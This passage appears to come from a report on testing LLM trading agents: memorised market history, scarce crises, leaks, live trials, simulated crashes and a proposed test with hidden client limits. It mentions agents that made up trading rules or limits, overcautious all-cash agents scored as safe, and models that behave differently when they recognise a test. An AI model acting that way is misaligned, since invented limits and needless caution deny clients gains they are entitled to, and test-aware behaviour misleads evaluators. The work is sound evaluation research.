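Recent experiments show how much market history models remember. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any market data. Its guesses had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the actual moves. For periods after its training data ends, the correlation was 0.25, which could be chance. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) describes work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues in which GPT-4o recalled closing values of the S&P 500 to within 1% for dates covered by its training data, but made very large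 errors for later dates.

An agent can also seem skilled at spotting danger because it remembers what happened. In *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training*, Wang (2026) asked agents how likely a stock was to fall another 10% after bad news. Wang scored them by AUC, the chance that an agent rates a stock that did fall further as riskier than one that didn't. Guessing scores 0.5. On events from 2020, an agent based on Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.73 when it could see the companies' names and dates, but only 0.57 when Wang hid them. The house buyer would benefit from an agent that was better at foreseeing crashes, but most of this one's advantage over guessing depended on knowing the company and date.

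However, a model can score well on past events without remembering them. In *Reading or Remembering?*, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) asked models about past economic growth, giving them only a date. Some of the models had trained only on text from before that date, so they couldn't have known the answer, but they still scored up to 0.64 on the same scale by relying on general expectations about different eras. A tester should therefore compare a modern model with one that can't remember the period, rather than with guessing. Most modern models in the study still did better than the models that couldn't remember the period.

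If the models tested in PortBench had memorized the crises during training, that should have helped them. Their failures are therefore more convincing than passes, which could be due to memorization.

Even if an agent has no memory of past crises, there are few to test it on. PortBench has three in 11 years of data, and only one was a sudden worldwide crash. Developers who keep adjusting an agent until it passes are fitting it to those three. If each version of a poor agent has an independent 10% chance of passing by luck, a developer who tries 20 versions has an 88% chance of finding at least one that passes, and may report only that one.

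Single runs are also noisy. In Wang's market tests, returns from two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed were 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models in 2026. Zhao and colleagues report one run for each model, profile and period, so another run could have reversed some of the narrow passes and failures. Other studies often leave out more basic safeguards. Of the 80 trading studies Xia and colleagues surveyed, only 50 reported using a test period that came after the training period, and only 47 reported trading costs.

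### Better data, live trials and invented crashes

Point-in-time data gives an agent only what had been published when it made each decision. Calendar dates can be too coarse to ensure this. Wang tested a simple rule that buys a stock after good company news and bets against it after bad news. When the test matched headlines to prices by calendar date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When the test used the exact time of publication and traded at the next opening, the rule lost 0.07%. The apparent profit came from trading at the day's closing price on headlines published after the market had closed.

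To find such leaks, Wang replays an agent's recorded decisions in copies of the market where everything after a chosen day is random. Whatever the agent saw up to that day should stay the same, so any difference means future information leaked. The check caught all 48 leaks Wang had planted when it used the agent's decision days, but it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data when it used fixed days.

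Clean data doesn't stop a model from using what it already remembers. Testers can mask the data by replacing company names with codes and dates with day numbers, but this doesn't always work. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) reports that neither masking nor telling a model to ignore later events stopped it from recalling past economic figures. A model might also recognise March 2020 from the price moves alone. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes an AI system for institutional investors, uses masking among other measures but doesn't claim that they remove lookahead bias. It suggests testing such systems on events that haven't happened yet.

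Testing on data from after a model's training cutoff solves the memory problem, but recent markets have been mild. From January to 11 November 2026, the largest drawdown of a fund that tracks the S&P 500 was 8.9%. For now, a test on a serious historical crisis has to use one that the model may remember from its training data.

Live trials avoid leaks and expose faults that a replay misses. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded real cryptocurrency for the people who had funded them, in a market of 12 memecoins. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) found no sign that these agents, or a later group that mostly traded with pretend money, could predict which way prices would move. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (2026) reports that testing before the launch had uncovered agents that made up trading rules.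 Such an agent could also invent a limit its client never had, or replace a real one.

But all 3,505 agents traded during the same three weeks, so the trial was only one test under one set of market conditions. Nobody can repeat those weeks with a later model or make the market crash during the trial. PortBench's own live test covered six models over 12 trading days in July 2026, which is far too short to show whether they would keep to a limit in a crisis.

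Invented crises can fill this gap because no model has read about them. *To Trade or Not to Trade* (2025) generated artificial price histories with realistic statistics and had language models write matching news stories about events such as cyberattacks or sudden policy changes. *CrashGym* (2026) uses a simulator that can run the same crash with and without an intervention, so researchers can isolate the intervention's effect. It can also switch off each mechanism that makes a crash worse. The results depend on how well the simulator imitates a real market. For example, if it doesn't account for buyers disappearing, selling during the simulated crash will be too easy.

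A simulation can also include other agents, whereas a replay of past prices assumes that the agent's trades don't affect the market. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated a market with 400 agents that sold when prices fell. These agents nearly doubled the size of a crash modelled on the one in 2010. If thousands of clients use the same model with the same drawdown rule, selling at the limit could be safe for any one of them but harmful when they all sell at once.

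### A test for limits nobody stated

None of these methods tests whether an agent can find a limit that its client never mentioned. The test proposed earlier would do this with a simulated house buyer who talks about the deposit only if asked. A fuller version would use pairs of clients, a pass mark that the agent can't see, and a change in the client's life partway through.

The two clients in a pair would be identical except for one fact that the agent could discover. For example, both might be 32, have $60,000 and type "grow this". One has paid a mortgage broker and will say, if asked, that the money is for a house deposit. The other has paid a dentist the same amount and has no plans for the money. Both accounts go through the same market, so any difference in how the agent invests for them, beyond the usual variation between runs, must come from that fact. An institutional pair could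 be two foundations with the same written mandate, where only one's past accounts show large grants due every June.

Only the scoring program would contain the pass mark, which here is at least $45,000 on the day of the purchase. In some of the pairs, one client's circumstances would change after five months. Their salary might stop arriving, or they might mention that the seller wants to complete the sale in month eight. Nobody would tell the agent that the change matters. The scoring program would record how long the agent took to ask about the change or adjust the portfolio. In some runs, the market would crash in the same month as the change.

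The test needs separate scores for breaches and needless caution. The table compares four agents on both, assuming as before that equities earn 5% a year more than cash and have a volatility of 20%.

| What the agent does | Client with a deposit: chance of losing part of it | Client without one: average gain missed | Average gap between the two clients' equity shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys only equities for everyone | 8% | $0 | 0 points |
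| Keeps everyone in cash | 0% | $3,500 | 0 points |
| Puts 25% in equities for everyone | 0% | $2,625 | 0 points |
| Finds 70% of deposits and protects them, and otherwise buys only equities | 2.4% | $0 | 53 points |

If the scorer counted only breaches, the agent that keeps every client in cash would score better than the only agent that tries to find out what its clients need. The scorer should also count unnecessary questions.

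Luck can hide a breach, as it did for PortBench's conservative portfolios in 2024, so the scoring program should also check every month whether the account would still cover the deposit if share prices halved. To show with 95% confidence that an agent breaks fewer than 1% of its clients' limits, researchers would need to test 299 clients with deposits and find no breaches. Those clients should face many different markets, because testing them all in one crash would provide evidence about only that crash.

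Several parts of this test already exist. Bakshi and colleagues gave models the same client twice and changed only the answer about risk. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) contains the 205 scenarios with hidden constraints mentioned earlier. Language models simulate the agent's surroundings, so new scenarios are fairly easy to write. *FINCOSMOS* (2026) hides a target investment strategy from an agent and uses programs rather than language models to check what the agent delivers. *ShiJianBench* (2026) compares simulated investors' results over a long period with and without an adviser. Choukhmane and colleagues included job loss in the lives they simulated, but they put it in each year's query, so the model didn't have to notice it.

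None of these combines a hidden financial limit with an agent that trades. The unannounced change partway through, the scores in dollars for both kinds of error, and the crash that coincides with a job loss are proposals. Making the simulated clients realistic may be the hardest part. If they answer every question promptly and accurately, the test will overstate how well agents do with real people, who forget things and ignore messages.

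### Models that recognise a test

Any such test assumes that an agent treats a simulated client as it would a real one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell records of tests from records of real use, drawn from conversations and coding sessions. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing scores 0.5. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model scored highest.

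These scores measure what models can do when asked directly, so they don't show that models consider, unprompted, whether a task is a test. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of all six models it studied differed between test prompts and real ones, enough for a simple classifier to separate the two fairly well.

The evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises several studies. In one, reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they did when they didn't say so. Another found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. But researchers have trained a model to behave differently when it recognises a test, and an outside evaluator declined to issue a safety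 assessment because a model seemed to know it was being evaluated. None of this work was about trading, so the size of the effect on an agent's investments is unknown.

An agent that suspects a test might ask the house buyer careful questions that it would skip with a real customer in a hurry. Li and colleagues point out that a model may instead behave worse if it believes its actions have no consequences. A trading agent that thought the $60,000 was imaginary might put all of it in equities.

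Hiding company names and dates so the agent can't recall what happened makes this problem worse, because real brokers don't label shares S01 or count days from zero. Testers may have to run a disguised test on past crises and a realistic one on current prices, then check whether the agent treats its clients the same way in both.

A firm could also run the agent on real clients' records, with their permission, and send its orders to a simulator instead of the market. The agent would see almost the same things it sees in normal use. In a random half of the runs, the firm could add a line telling the agent that this is a test. If the agent held noticeably less in equities or asked more questions in those runs, its results in other tests would be a poor guide to how it treats clients. Such a difference matters less for limits that code enforces regardless of what the model believes.
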